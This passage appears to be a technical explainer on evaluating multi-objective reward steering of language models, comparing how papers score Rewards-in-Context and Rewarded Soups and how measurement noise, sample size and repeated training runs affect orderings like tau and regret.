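The scores aren't directly comparable because they use different scales. Controllability runs from 0 to 1 and tau from −1 to 1, so each failed pair lowers tau by twice as much. In the last row, the controllability of 0.80 represents nearly twice as many failures as the tau of 0.78.

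Controllability is also the only one of the two scores that always counts a pair as a failure when one result dominates the other. This could explain some of the difference for Rewards-in-Context, which had several dominated results in the Bone Soup experiments.

The difference in definitions can't explain why the papers' results differ for Rewarded Soups, which had no dominated results for harmlessness and helpfulness in the Bone Soup experiments. Nine pairs would have failed under either definition, so the models or the measurements must have differed between the papers.

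The papers agree that Rewards-in-Context is worse than Rewarded Soups at ordering humour against helpfulness. They disagree about which method is better for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the margin in each paper is one failed pair, which is too small to support a ranking.

The papers also disagree about the quality of the results. For both pairs of objectives, Rewards-in-Context did better than Rewarded Soups in the experiments of Yang et al. and He et al., but worse in the Bone Soup experiments and those of Lee et al. For harmlessness and helpfulness, Lee et al. found a gap of about 2.2 in hypervolume between the two methods, but the standard deviations over five training runs were only 0.08 for Rewarded Soups and 0.22 for Rewards-in-Context.

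Random variation between training runs is therefore unlikely to explain a reversal of that size. Differences in set-up are a more likely explanation. Lee and colleagues used BeaverTails instead of HH-RLHF for these figures, each group tuned the baselines itself, and the reference points differ. A new method's lead over a baseline in one paper is weak evidence of how it would compare with another group's version of that baseline.

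### Is an ordering like C's real?

In a real test, noise could easily put C's settings in the wrong order because their average scores are so close. Suppose the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.2 at every setting, and the tester draws new questions for each setting. With 2,000 questions per setting, as in the Rewards-in-Context test, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.006. C's neighbouring settings differ by only 0.005 in average score, so noise would reverse a given pair about one time in five.

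The table shows the average tau that a tester would measure, using only the first reward.

| Questions per setting | C | B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 12,800 | 0.98 | 0 |

Adding questions helps distinguish a weak response from none, because C's tau approaches 1 as the averages become more precise, while B's stays around 0. B's tau is undefined only in the noiseless example. In practice, tiny random differences would put B's results in some order, and in about one in 24 sweeps of five settings, that order would give a tau of 0.8 or more.

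Repeating the sweep guards against such luck. B's average tau over ten independent sweeps would rarely be far from 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. C's average would be around 0.79 with 2,000 questions per setting, and clearly above 0 even with 500.

A tester would need 12,800 questions per setting for C, but at most 32 for A, to make neighbouring averages differ by two standard errors. Asking the same questions at every setting reduces the number, because some questions get high scores whatever the weights, and that variation cancels out. If the scores at two settings had a correlation of 0.75 across questions, the tester would need 3,200 per setting for C.

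Noise also inflates measured regret, because the formula picks the highest of several noisy results. B's true regret is zero, but with 2,000 questions per setting and independent noise in the two rewards, its measured regret would average about 0.004, four times C's true regret. A tester can avoid this by using half the questions to find the best setting for each user and the other half to measure the gain.

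Asking a model more questions can't show whether a second training run would produce the same ordering. He and colleagues give one tau for each method and pair of objectives, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues report rho only for the agents they selected. Lee and colleagues give averages and standard deviations over five runs, but not for an ordering score. To claim that a training method reliably produces even a weak response like C's, a tester would have to train several models and run the whole sweep on each.

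De las Heras Molins and colleagues give PPO's expected utility in the battle game as 2.307 ± 1.243. They describe the variation in its returns as negligible, so most of that spread must come from applying different weights to nearly the same returns. The margin therefore doesn't show how much the score would change if they ran the test again.
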